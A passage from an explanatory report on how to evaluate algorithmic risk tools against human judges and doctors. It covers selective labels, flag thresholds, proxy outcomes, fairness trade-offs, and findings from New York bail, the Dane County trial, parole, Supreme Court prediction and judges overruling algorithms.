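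Another approach is to look for a rule that would be better than the current one whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study how a court or company can tell whether another rule would be more accurate than its current one without being less fair. They measure accuracy separately for two groups, such as two races, and fairness by how close the two groups are in the share of people flagged. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one.

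One test assumes that every missing outcome would have proved the existing rule right. Suppose the rule recommends jail for 100 people whom an alternative would release. Judges overrode the rule and released 80 of them, 10 of whom offended. The other 20 stayed in jail, so the test assumes that all of them would have offended. Even then, the existing rule is wrong about 70 of the 100 people, and the alternative is wrong about only 30. The alternative's advantage here is certain because this is the worst possible assumption for it.

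Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that if the existing rule falls short of the frontier even after this favourable treatment, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They assume that both kinds of error are equally bad. The result could matter in American employment law, where a hiring practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. But when many outcomes are missing, the test can fail to detect a better rule. To locate the frontier exactly, the researchers also need the assumption behind simple imputation, that people with missing outcomes resemble people with the same recorded facts whose outcomes are known.

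### Randomising the advice

A court can learn more by choosing at random which cases come with the algorithm's advice, as Dane County did with the PSA. The judge still makes every decision, so the court doesn't have to let an untested algorithm decide who is released.

Suppose the trial has 1,000 defendants in each group, and ignore chance differences between the groups.

| | Judge alone | Judge with algorithm |
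| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailed | 200 | 190 |
| Released and offended (false negatives) | 100 | 95 |
| Released and did not offend (true negatives) | 700 | 715 |

Nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have offended if released. But because the court formed the groups at random, both contain the same number of people who would not offend if released. Each of these people is a true negative if the judge released them and a false positive if the judge jailed them. The group with the algorithm has 15 more true negatives, so it must have 15 fewer false positives.

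Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this in general. Let FN, FP and TN be the shares of false negatives, false positives and true negatives, with the subscript 1 for cases with advice and 0 for cases without. Since FP + TN is the same in both groups,

FP₁ − FP₀ = −(TN₁ − TN₀)

and the change in total harm is

(FN₁ − FN₀) − c × (TN₁ − TN₀)

The court can see everything in the last expression. In the example, the advice reduces harm by 5 + 15c per 1,000 cases. The level of harm remains unknown, because the judge alone could have made anywhere from 15 to 200 needless detentions, but the judge with the algorithm made 15 fewer whatever that number is.

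This result needs no assumption about what judges know or how they use it, but it does require the advice to affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge told defendants their risk scores and this frightened some of them into turning up to court, the calculation would be wrong. Advice in one case also must not change decisions in others, as it might if the judge gradually adopted the PSA's way of scoring risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests partly to make such spillovers less likely.

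Their measure also ignores whether a harsher decision works. In Dane County, some people pay cash bail and go free. If one of them then commits a crime, the judge's decision to impose cash bail still counts as correct, as long as the person would also have offended without it.

The trial can't give an exact result for the algorithm alone, because the algorithm never makes the decision. In the first example, the judge jailed 120 people whom the algorithm would have released, so we don't know which of them would have offended if released. For each person who would have, following the algorithm adds a false negative, with a harm of 1. For each person who would not, it removes a false positive, with a harm of c. Each unknown outcome can change the comparison by 1 + c, so the range of possible results is 120 × (1 + c) wide.

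Combining the two groups can narrow this range. Of the 800 people in the first group whom the algorithm would release, the judge, deciding alone, released 680, of whom 640 behaved and 40 offended. Suppose that in the second group, the judge with advice released 705 of the 800, of whom 670 behaved and 35 offended. Since the groups are alike, at least 670 of the 800 in each would behave if released, and at least 40 would offend. That leaves 90 outcomes unknown, compared with 120 using only the first group or 95 using only the second.

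Researchers can use the same trial to evaluate any algorithm whose recommendations they can calculate from the records, even one that no judge saw. The range will be narrow if the algorithm would release few people whom the judges jailed.

### The threshold trap

Even when every outcome is known, a comparison can be unfair if one side acts much more often than the other. In the 1,000-case example, the human and the algorithm each flagged 200 people, and the algorithm made fewer errors of both kinds. If the developer lowers the threshold so that the algorithm flags 400, it catches 85 of the 100 bad outcomes, with 315 false positives.

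| | Human, 200 flags | Algorithm, 200 flags | Algorithm, 400 flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad outcomes caught | 50 | 65 | 85 |
| Needless flags | 150 | 135 | 315 |
| Total harm if c = 1/20 | 57.5 | 41.75 | 30.75 |
| Total harm if c = 1/9 | 66.7 | 50 | 50 |
| Total harm if c = 1 | 200 | 170 | 330 |

A report that the algorithm makes more than twice as many needless flags as the human would be accurate but misleading. The algorithm ranks cases as well as before, and a different threshold would remove the problem. With the surgeons' loss ratio of 1/9, the two thresholds do equally well, because the 200 extra flags catch 20 more bad outcomes but lead to 180 needless interventions.

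The Dane County comparison of the judge with the PSA alone tests the PSA's risk scores and its recommendation formula together. When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher, and following it would have led to more needless bail. This doesn't show that the scores rank people less well than the judge does, because the formula may be too harsh. The trial data could be used to test a milder one.

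One solution is to set the algorithm's threshold so that it flags as many people as the human does. If it then misses fewer bad outcomes, it also makes fewer needless flags, so people can agree that it is better even if they disagree about how to weigh the two errors. Kleinberg and colleagues did this by holding the release rate at the judges' level. They also asked how many fewer people the algorithm could jail without increasing crime.

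Comparing at equal flag rates is less useful when the human's threshold is itself in question, as when a hospital wants to know whether it should do fewer biopsies. The hospital can instead compare total harm over a range of loss ratios, choosing the algorithm's best threshold for each. But some of the benefit may come from doing fewer biopsies rather than from the algorithm, and the hospital could get that part by asking its doctors to raise their threshold.

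Pooling several judges' decisions can also make the judges look worse at assessing risk than they are. Suppose two judges rank defendants perfectly, but one jails the riskiest 10% and the other the riskiest 30%. Together they jail 20%, but they make mistakes that an algorithm that ranks defendants equally well would avoid by applying a single 20% threshold. The court would benefit from that consistency, but the algorithm's advantage wouldn't show that the judges can't tell who is dangerous.

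### Aims the prediction leaves out

An algorithm can also do better in a comparison because the judge has to consider more than the risk of offending. Suppose that, of the 120 people the judge released but the algorithm would jail, 40 are the only carers of young children. The judge may have known they were risky and released them anyway because jailing them would harm the children. If the comparison counts only offences, these releases look like bad predictions.

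The children's welfare is an omitted payoff, and better data on defendants' risk would not fix this. The court needs to decide whether the judge may consider the children at all. If so, it needs to include their welfare in the comparison.

New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. But judges might also have cared about violent crime or about how many Black and Hispanic defendants they jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked how the algorithm would affect these outcomes too. If an algorithm does at least as well as the judges on every aim, nobody has to decide how much weight each aim deserves.

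This check works only for aims that someone has measured, so it can't cover sentencing aims such as retribution. The same problem arises in hiring if a manager values how well people work together but the algorithm predicts only individual sales. An algorithm for diagnosis usually leaves out fewer aims, because a doctor deciding whether a tumour is malignant has little else to consider until choosing a treatment.

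### Outcomes that stand in for other outcomes

Studies of reoffending often use arrests or convictions as a proxy for crime, although the police never find out about many crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which courts can record accurately and which depend less on how many police officers an area has.

In the best-known example of a harmful proxy, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm in 2019 that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Even if the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score, and extra care could go to the wrong people.

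A proxy can also make a comparison with human judgement unfair. Suppose a nurse gives priority to a very ill patient who rarely gets to a clinic and so costs little, while the algorithm ranks a healthier patient who costs more above them. If researchers score both choices by the patients' later costs, the algorithm's will appear better. The algorithm will tend to do better in such comparisons because it learned to predict costs, while the nurse was judging how ill the patients were.

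*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that giving an algorithm more information can make this worse. For example, suppose 30% of defendants from each of two neighbourhoods will commit a crime, but the police catch two-thirds of offenders in one and one-third in the other. The arrest rates will be 20% and 10%. An algorithm that uses defendants' neighbourhoods will predict arrests better than one that doesn't, but it will wrongly rate people from the more heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as dangerous.

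*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that people who publish medical data say which labels are proxies and who chose them. A hospital can go further by measuring the real outcome for a sample of patients, for example by counting chronic illnesses among patients with the same cost score to see whether one group is consistently sicker. A court has no equally good measure of undetected crime, so it should be more cautious about conclusions based on arrests.

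### Why error rates and predictive value cannot all be equal

People often want an algorithm to treat groups equally, but there are several ways to measure equality. One is equal error rates, where the algorithm catches the same share of bad cases in each group (the true-positive rate) and flags the same share of harmless ones (the false-positive rate). Another is equal predictive value, where a flag is equally likely to be right in each group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that an algorithm generally can't achieve both when the groups have different base rates of bad cases.

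This follows from the shares of correct and wrong flags worked out earlier, P × TPR and (1 − P) × FPR, where P is now a group's base rate. If V is the share of the group's flags that are right, dividing the first by the second gives

V/(1 − V) = P/(1 − P) × TPR/FPR

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different P, they must also have different V. Suppose the algorithm from the 1,000-case example keeps its TPR of 65% and its FPR of 15% in both groups.

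| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags | 65 | 195 |
| Wrong flags | 135 | 105 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32.5% | 65% |

Someone in the first group could fairly complain that a flag is much less likely to be correct for people like them. To lower the share of correct flags in the second group to 32.5% while still catching 195 bad cases, the algorithm would have to flag 405 harmless people there instead of 105. Its false-positive rate in that group would rise to 58%, compared with 15% in the first.

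The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the algorithm never flags anyone needlessly. Otherwise, no change to the algorithm will remove it. The formula also applies to judges and doctors, because it does not depend on how anyone decides whom to flag. So unequal error rates are not by themselves a reason to prefer a judge to an algorithm, since the judge's may be more unequal.

Whether a study finds a tool fair can depend on the measure it uses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies. It found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. The review relied on predictive value, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

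Selective labels and proxies complicate these measures further. A court can't calculate a judge's false-positive rate without knowing how many jailed defendants would have been harmless if released. And if police arrest one group more readily, arrest data may show different base rates for groups that offend at the same rate.

### A checklist for evaluating a system

- Describe the practice the algorithm would replace, including any checklist people already use, and add the options of acting on everyone and acting on no one.
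- Name the outcome that matters and the one the data record. If they differ, measure the real outcome for at least a sample of cases.
- List the other aims of the decision, and check whether the algorithm makes any of them worse.
- Test the algorithm on cases that its developers did not use to build it, preferably from the place where it will operate and from a later period.
- Count the cases in which the human and the algorithm disagree, and find out how many of their outcomes are missing.
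- Work out how bad the missing outcomes would have to be to reverse the result, and ask people who know the work whether that is plausible.
- Compare the systems at the same flag rate, then over the range of loss ratios that the people affected would accept.
- Report error rates and predictive value for each group, for the human as well as for the algorithm.
- If a person will keep making the final decision, choose at random which cases come with the algorithm's advice.

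## Algorithms against judges: what the studies found

The largest comparison of an algorithm with judges covers bail hearings in New York City. Kleinberg and colleagues obtained records of all arrests there between November 2008 and November 2013. In 758,027 of these arrests, a judge had to decide whether the defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. About 74% of the defendants were released before trial. Of those released, 15% later missed a court date and 26% were rearrested.

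The researchers kept 203,338 cases back for a final check. They used four-fifths of the rest to build an algorithm that predicts missed court dates, and the remaining fifth, about 111,000 cases, to test it. The algorithm adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants by a few facts, such as whether they have missed court before, and each new tree gives most weight to the cases that the earlier ones predicted worst. The researchers gave the algorithm about fifty facts for each case, covering the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age.

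The algorithm's AUC was 0.71, no better than that of some simple pretrial tools, but it ranked defendants better than judges did.

The clearest sign that judges were not picking out the safe defendants came from the 1% the algorithm rated riskiest. It gave them a 63% chance of missing court, and judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56% missed a court date, 63% were rearrested, and about 5% were rearrested for murder, rape or robbery.

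### What the algorithm might have achieved

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a court that jails people strictly in order of predicted risk. The table shows their results converted to numbers per 1,000 defendants.

| | Jailed | Released and missed court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 264 | 85 |
| Algorithm, with as many missed court dates | 154 | 113 |

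These produced the study's best-known figures, that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here means missing a court date, because that was the only risk New York law let judges consider. With the same number of people in jail, rearrests would have fallen by only 11%, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13%. An algorithm trained to predict those three crimes could have reduced them by 57%, and it would still have beaten the judges on missed court dates.

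Nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released, so part of the gain is an estimate. But most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and their outcomes are on record. Even under the previous section's worst-case assumption about the people in jail, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by about 14%, or the number of people in jail by about 18%.

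The judges might have had good reasons for their decisions, and Kleinberg and colleagues tested several. The algorithm's gains were about the same when it had to match the release rate in each three-month period, so full jails don't seem to explain why judges released risky people. Among the people judges released without asking for any money, the riskiest 1% missed court 59% of the time, so misjudging how much bail would keep risky defendants in jail can't explain all these releases.

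New York's judges did not jail the riskiest people first, as they would have if they had known these defendants were risky but thought jail was worse. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth did. All of these extra people could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The rest were less risky than some of the people these judges released.

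The same pattern appeared in records of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large American counties between 1990 and 2009. For these cases, the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested. Judges following its predictions could have reduced missed court dates and rearrests by 19% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed 24.5% fewer people with no increase in either outcome. This result is less secure than New York's because the records don't identify the judges, so researchers couldn't compare lenient judges with strict ones.

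Much of the gain doesn't require machine learning. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, also beat New York's judges, and the decision trees increased the gains by only about a quarter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest that machine learning is limited by the data, which usually consist of a few facts such as age and criminal history.

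### Who would be in jail

The New York algorithm did not use race, but other facts, such as prior arrests, can be correlated with race. When the number of people jailed was the same, racial and ethnic minorities made up about the same share of them under the algorithm (90.1%) as under the judges (88.9%).

Kleinberg and colleagues also claim that an algorithm can reduce both disparities and missed court dates, but this is true only with an added rule. In one version, the court can jail no more Black defendants and no more Hispanic defendants than the judges did, and almost all of the benefit remains. In a stricter version, neither group can make up a larger share of those jailed than of all defendants (together they were about 82% of defendants). Missed court dates then fall by 23.0%, compared with 24.7% without the added rule.

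That is a small difference in missed court dates, but the rule requires the court to rank each group separately. The court could then jail a white defendant and release a Black defendant with the same predicted risk. American courts might not permit this, and some people would think it unfair even if they wanted the disparity reduced. Others would reply that the current disparity partly results from how police choose whom to arrest. The simulation can't settle this disagreement, but it shows that a court could reduce the disparity and keep most of the algorithm's advantage.

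### Why the judges did worse

To find out what was going wrong, Kleinberg and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behaviour. It used no data on who missed court. If judges were making good use of things only they could see, such as a defendant's manner, they should have done better than the algorithm that imitated them.

The judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated their decisions. The second most lenient group of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more people than the most lenient group, and this cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number of extra people in the order set by the imitating algorithm would have cut missed court dates by 13.4%. Overall, the imitating algorithm achieved about half the improvement of the algorithm that predicted risk.

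Part of this could have come from averaging, since the imitation learned from many judges. So the researchers built separate models of individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and these beat the judges too. Goldberg had found the same with his psychologists. New York's judges were responding to something beyond the record, and it made their decisions worse on average.

The judges also put too much weight on the current charge. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they tended to release high-risk people charged with something minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Other research suggests that judges use fewer facts than they think. In a 1975 study, judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment, a rule that used only two factors best described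 how three-quarters of the participants made bail decisions. If judges already follow something like a simple rule, replacing it with a better one may deprive defendants of less individual attention than it seems to.

### A stricter test of the same judges

Kleinberg's comparison pools the judges, so it relies on them having broadly similar aims and information. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that examines each judge separately and gives them much more benefit of the doubt. It looks for decisions that neither private information nor a reasonable threshold could explain.

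Suppose a judge sees many young defendants of the same race. The judge releases some from the group with the highest predicted risk, and 45% of those released miss court. The judge also jails some from the group with the lowest predicted risk, and evidence from more lenient judges shows that at most 20% of those jailed would have missed court. A judge who accepts a risk of 45% should also accept one of 20%. The judge's private information doesn't explain the choice, because both percentages describe the people the judge selected after using that information.

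In this example, the test assumes that the judge may be more lenient towards young people or towards one race, but otherwise regards all needless detentions as equally bad. A judge who released risky defendants because they had children to look after could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, therefore repeated the test under several assumptions about which facts, including whether the charge was a felony, affect a judge's aims.

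Rambachan and Ludwig tested the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, together about 243,000. Depending on the assumption, between five and eight of the 25 failed after a correction for the number of tests. The lower figure is the basis for the claim that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The other judges may have made mistakes too, since the test catches only mistakes that nothing else could explain. When rearrests were counted as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed.

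The judges who failed the test treated very safe and very risky defendants too much alike. For each of these judges, the most serious mistakes concerned defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and more often than not these defendants were Black. The test found no mistakes among defendants in the middle.

This affects how a court should use an algorithm. Rambachan simulated replacing judges only in the two extreme fifths, where they had made mistakes. The results were never worse than the judges' own and in some cases were up to 20% better. Replacing the judges in every case could make results up to 25% worse, depending on how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date. For the judges who had failed the test, full replacement either did not improve results or made them worse when a needless detention counted as between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date.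 This is probably because the judges had made no clear mistakes in the middle of the range and may have known something useful about those defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues, however, found that their algorithm beat each of the 25 busiest judges. The results differ mostly because the two studies make different comparisons. Kleinberg's main simulation estimates how jailed defendants would most likely have behaved if released, and it holds the release rate fixed. Rambachan compares the worst results that the data allow, and lets the rule set its own release rate. A rule with a poorer worst case could still do better in practice, so Rambachan's ambiguous result is a reason for caution about fully replacing judges, not evidence that replacing them would fail.

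Both studies describe courts as they were before 2014. New York changed its bail law in 2019, and Yale Scientific's *An Algorithmic Jury* reports that the new law let people arrested for nonviolent crimes go free without bail, whatever their risk. By one estimate, the law could reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial by 43%, about as much as the algorithm could have. The estimate doesn't show how the law would affect missed court dates, which the algorithm held constant. Still, a legislature that wants fewer people in jail has options that don't involve prediction.

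### The trial in Dane County

The New York results come from simulations, and no judge there saw the algorithm. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received advice from a statistical rule, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in randomly chosen hearings. Interim results from 1,891 first arrests showed no significant improvement in the judges' decisions (see the first section).

One reason may be that the judge often rejected the PSA's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that decisions made without the PSA differed from its recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and those made with it differed only a little less often. The judge also didn't reliably distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. The researchers again found no significant improvement when they looked separately at cases in which the PSA had recommended cash bail and cases in which it had not.

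Following the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail. The difference was clearest for men and for non-white defendants. There was no clear difference in the number of released defendants who went on to commit a crime.

The data therefore favour the judge only if the loss ratio is at least 1.78. Below that they are inconclusive, and they don't favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Many people would put the ratio below 1, since being the victim of a crime is usually worse than having to pay a deposit. Others would put it much higher, because people who can't pay may lose a job or a home while they wait in jail.

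Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the cases where the PSA would help most. The best policy they found was to show it to the judge only when the defendant had high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, along with a warning for violence. This is similar to Rambachan's finding that judges have most trouble with defendants at the extremes. The policy would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

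### A language model as the judge

The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, the same facts the PSA received in each case and asked it to recommend either cash bail or release. Like the PSA, it was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless cash bail, both overall and in every group they examined. It would not clearly have prevented more crime.

Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence about them. The test also gave the model little chance to use its main advantage, the ability to read documents such as a police report or a hearing transcript. It received only a short list of facts, which a simple formula can handle just as well. Its harshness could also come from where its threshold was set, and a test that allows only two answers can't rule that out.

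A better test could use the data Ben-Michael and colleagues have published, without a new trial. Someone could ask a current model to estimate each defendant's risk as a percentage, then compare those estimates with the judge's decisions at several thresholds. Testing whether the model can also use written documents would require the court files.

### Why the New York and Dane County results can both be right

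In New York, an algorithm appeared much better than the judges, while in Dane County one appeared no better and possibly worse. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | New York | Dane County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | Decision trees built from local cases | The PSA, a national score based on nine facts |
| How often it acts | As often as the judges | More often than the judge |
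| Main outcome | Missed court date | New crime |
| Treatment of unseen outcomes | Estimated, then checked against worse assumptions | Every possibility allowed |
| Cases used in the test | About 111,000 | 1,891 |

The second row probably matters most. The New York algorithm had to jail the same number of people as the judges, so it could succeed only by choosing better whom to jail. The PSA's recommendations come from a fixed formula that was stricter than the judge, so they could lead to more needless bail even if the PSA ranks people well.

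The PSA is also cruder than the New York algorithm. It gives whole-number points for a few facts so that court staff can add them up by hand, and its designers did not fit it to Dane County. The New York algorithm was trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases and could account for how the facts combine. But a plain logistic regression also beat New York's judges, so the PSA's simplicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

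The outcomes also differ. A missed court date may depend mostly on a defendant's habits, which the record of earlier missed dates captures directly. Whether someone is arrested for a new crime also depends on the police. New York's judges may also have been worse than Dane County's, or had less time for each case.

Finally, a difference between algorithm and judge was harder to establish in the Dane County study, which made no assumptions about what people would have done without cash bail and had less than a fiftieth as many cases as the New York study. An algorithm could have been modestly better than the judge without the trial showing it. The trial still found more needless bail, so a court considering the PSA's standard recommendations should take that finding seriously. A court considering a locally built model can learn more from the New York study, but only about what such a model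 might achieve if judges followed it.

### Can untrained people predict as well as an algorithm?

Researchers can avoid the problem of unseen outcomes by asking people to predict what happened to defendants who were released. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online who had no legal experience, gave them short descriptions of defendants, and asked whether each defendant would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the commercial tool COMPAS.

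This embarrassed the tool's defenders and led to the claim, repeated in *Psychological AI*, that COMPAS predicts no better than poorly paid online workers. But the participants had help that judges don't get, since they learned right after each prediction whether it was correct.

In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 600 people. Yale Scientific reports that with instant feedback, participants were right 64% of the time, about as often as before. Lin's team then made the task more realistic by showing some participants longer criminal histories, asking about violent crime, which is rarer, and no longer telling people whether they were right. The algorithm then did substantially better than the humans. For violent crime without feedback, people were right 60% of the time and the algorithm 89%.

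The gap of 29 points exaggerates the algorithm's skill. So few of the defendants committed a violent crime that predicting "no" for every defendant would also have been right 89% of the time. On a measure that accounts for this, the algorithm scored 67%, still better than the people.

Feedback seems to have helped mainly by teaching people the base rate. People who got feedback lowered their predictions, while those who didn't kept predicting far too much violence. A court could give judges some of this benefit simply by telling them how many defendants like the one in front of them go on to commit a violent crime. Judges rarely learn this rate for themselves. Lin points out that a judge may wait two years to learn whether a defendant reoffended, and often never finds out.

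It isn't clear whether these experiments overstate or understate how well judges predict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants saw only relevant facts in a consistent format, whereas a judge has to pick them out from police reports, victims' statements and arguments. But participants couldn't see the defendant or question anyone, and they had none of a judge's experience. The experiments are good evidence that people predict poorly from a written record without feedback, but they can't show how much a judge gains from the hearing itself. The evidence from New York is a better guide to that.

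### Parole and sentencing

Parole boards face much the same problem as bail judges, and researchers have been comparing them with statistical rules since Burgess. Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus studied people whom New York State's parole board released between 2012 and 2015. They used machine learning to predict who would be arrested within three years, then simulated a board that released the lowest-risk prisoners first. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the rate of arrests, either overall or for violent felonies. It could also have eliminated racial disparities in release.

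Parole allows a check that bail doesn't, because prisoners who are refused parole usually leave prison when their sentences end, and researchers can then see what some of them do. Laqueur and Copus used these people to test whether their predictions held for prisoners the board had thought too risky to release. The check isn't perfect, because those prisoners were older when they left and had spent longer in prison, but it is better than assuming that the board had no private information.

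New York's parole board has to consider the seriousness of the original crime as well as the risk of another one. It may refuse to release a 55-year-old man who committed a murder at 20, even if he is very unlikely to reoffend, and the simulation would count this as a mistake. If the public wants the board to keep punishing such people, the algorithm's advantage is smaller than it appears, but if the board's task is only to protect the public, many prisoners are being held for no good reason.

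In sentencing, where judges have even more aims to balance, an algorithm's recommendations can bring a trade-off instead of a clear improvement. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated that always following it would have meant shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. That was roughly what the legislature wanted, but someone who cares more about preventing crime could prefer the judges' decisions.

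### Predicting the Supreme Court

Researchers have also tried to predict what judges will decide. Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a statistical model's forecasts for the US Supreme Court's 2002–03 term with those of legal experts, all made before the Court ruled. The model used six facts about each case, such as the type of dispute and which appeals court it came from. The experts, who were law professors and appellate lawyers, could use anything they knew about the law or the justices.

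The model predicted 75% of the Court's decisions correctly, and the experts predicted 59%. But they were almost equally good at predicting the votes of individual justices, at 67% for the model and 68% for the experts. The model did better on decisions because it made fewer of the mistakes that changed the predicted result. A forecaster who gets one justice wrong in an 8–1 decision still predicts the right result, but the same mistake in a 5–4 decision can make the predicted result wrong.

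This is a striking result for Meehl's side, because the experts had all the model's information and much more. But it covers only one term, with 68 cases decided by nine justices who had sat together for years. That stability suited a model built from their past votes, which would have been a poorer guide after a new appointment.

A later model, described in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, covered nearly two centuries of cases and many changes of justice. It correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of votes. But in modern times the Court has reversed most of the decisions it agrees to review, so someone who always predicted a reversal would also be right more often than not. Over the past century, the model beat a simple baseline by only about 5%. The study didn't compare it with legal experts, who might do no better than the baseline.

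## What changes when an algorithm is put to use

The New York simulations assumed that judges would do whatever the algorithm recommended. Real courts and hospitals nearly always leave the final decision to a person, who can ignore the advice, follow it selectively or use it for their own purposes.

A person and an algorithm can do better together than either would alone only if they make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them to trust when they disagree. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the algorithm was wrong 170 times and the human 200 times. Suppose both were wrong in the same 120 cases. They would then disagree in 130 others, with the algorithm right in 80 and the human in 50. A person who always knew which answer to believe would make only 120 errors. Someone who tossed a coin in each disagreement would make about 185, more than the algorithm alone. To beat the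 algorithm, the person has to choose correctly in more than 80 of the 130 disagreements, or about 62%.

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if people need the same skill to do a task well and to notice when the AI is wrong.

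Research on doctors had suggested the same. *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 studies of doctors who read medical images with and without software. Of the 107 results with a significance test, 54 showed an improvement, 4 a decline and 49 no clear change. But in the six studies that resembled ordinary practice, 16 of 20 results showed no difference. A typical study had four doctors and a set of images in which 44% of cases had the disease, far more than a screening clinic would see. The software dates from before mid-2019, so the review is better evidence about how doctors use advice than about what current systems can do.

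### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a risk algorithm for years. In each of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judge saw scores for the risk of a missed court date and of a new arrest, along with a recommendation. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings tended to last less than five minutes. Any extra information they had therefore came mostly from parts of the report that the algorithm did not use, and seldom from meeting the defendant.

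Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York, but they did so for each judge separately. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how often the 85% with the lowest scores would have missed court or committed a new offence.

Some of those low scorers were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Defendants got their judges more or less at random, so for all defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Assuming the best and then the worst about everyone in jail would have been useless, because it puts the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm anywhere between 0% and 98%.

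An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. About 69% of the judges seem to have done worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to jail.

I would trust the 90% more than the 69%. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released got into trouble. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the people in jail would have got into trouble, though many of them had high risk scores. If the 14.7% is too low by one point, which is its standard error, the 9% becomes about 15%, and the judges as a group did about as well as chance. The 90% changes less under different assumptions. When the researchers extended the line only as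 far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possibility beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The judges who probably beat the algorithm overruled it about as often as the others did. They weren't more experienced, and their party and sex made no clear difference. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

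The two groups also used the recorded facts in almost the same way. Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions from those facts, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists, and the models for the two groups performed nearly identically. But the better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm didn't have.

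The worse judges were harder on defendants who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were easier on people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. They also overreacted when police arrested some other released defendant for a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

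Some of the better judges' advantage may come from reducing defendants' risk rather than estimating it better. They were about 13 percentage points more likely than the worse judges to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while the worse judges relied more on cash bail. The supervision or treatment may have kept some people out of trouble.

### Sentencing in Virginia

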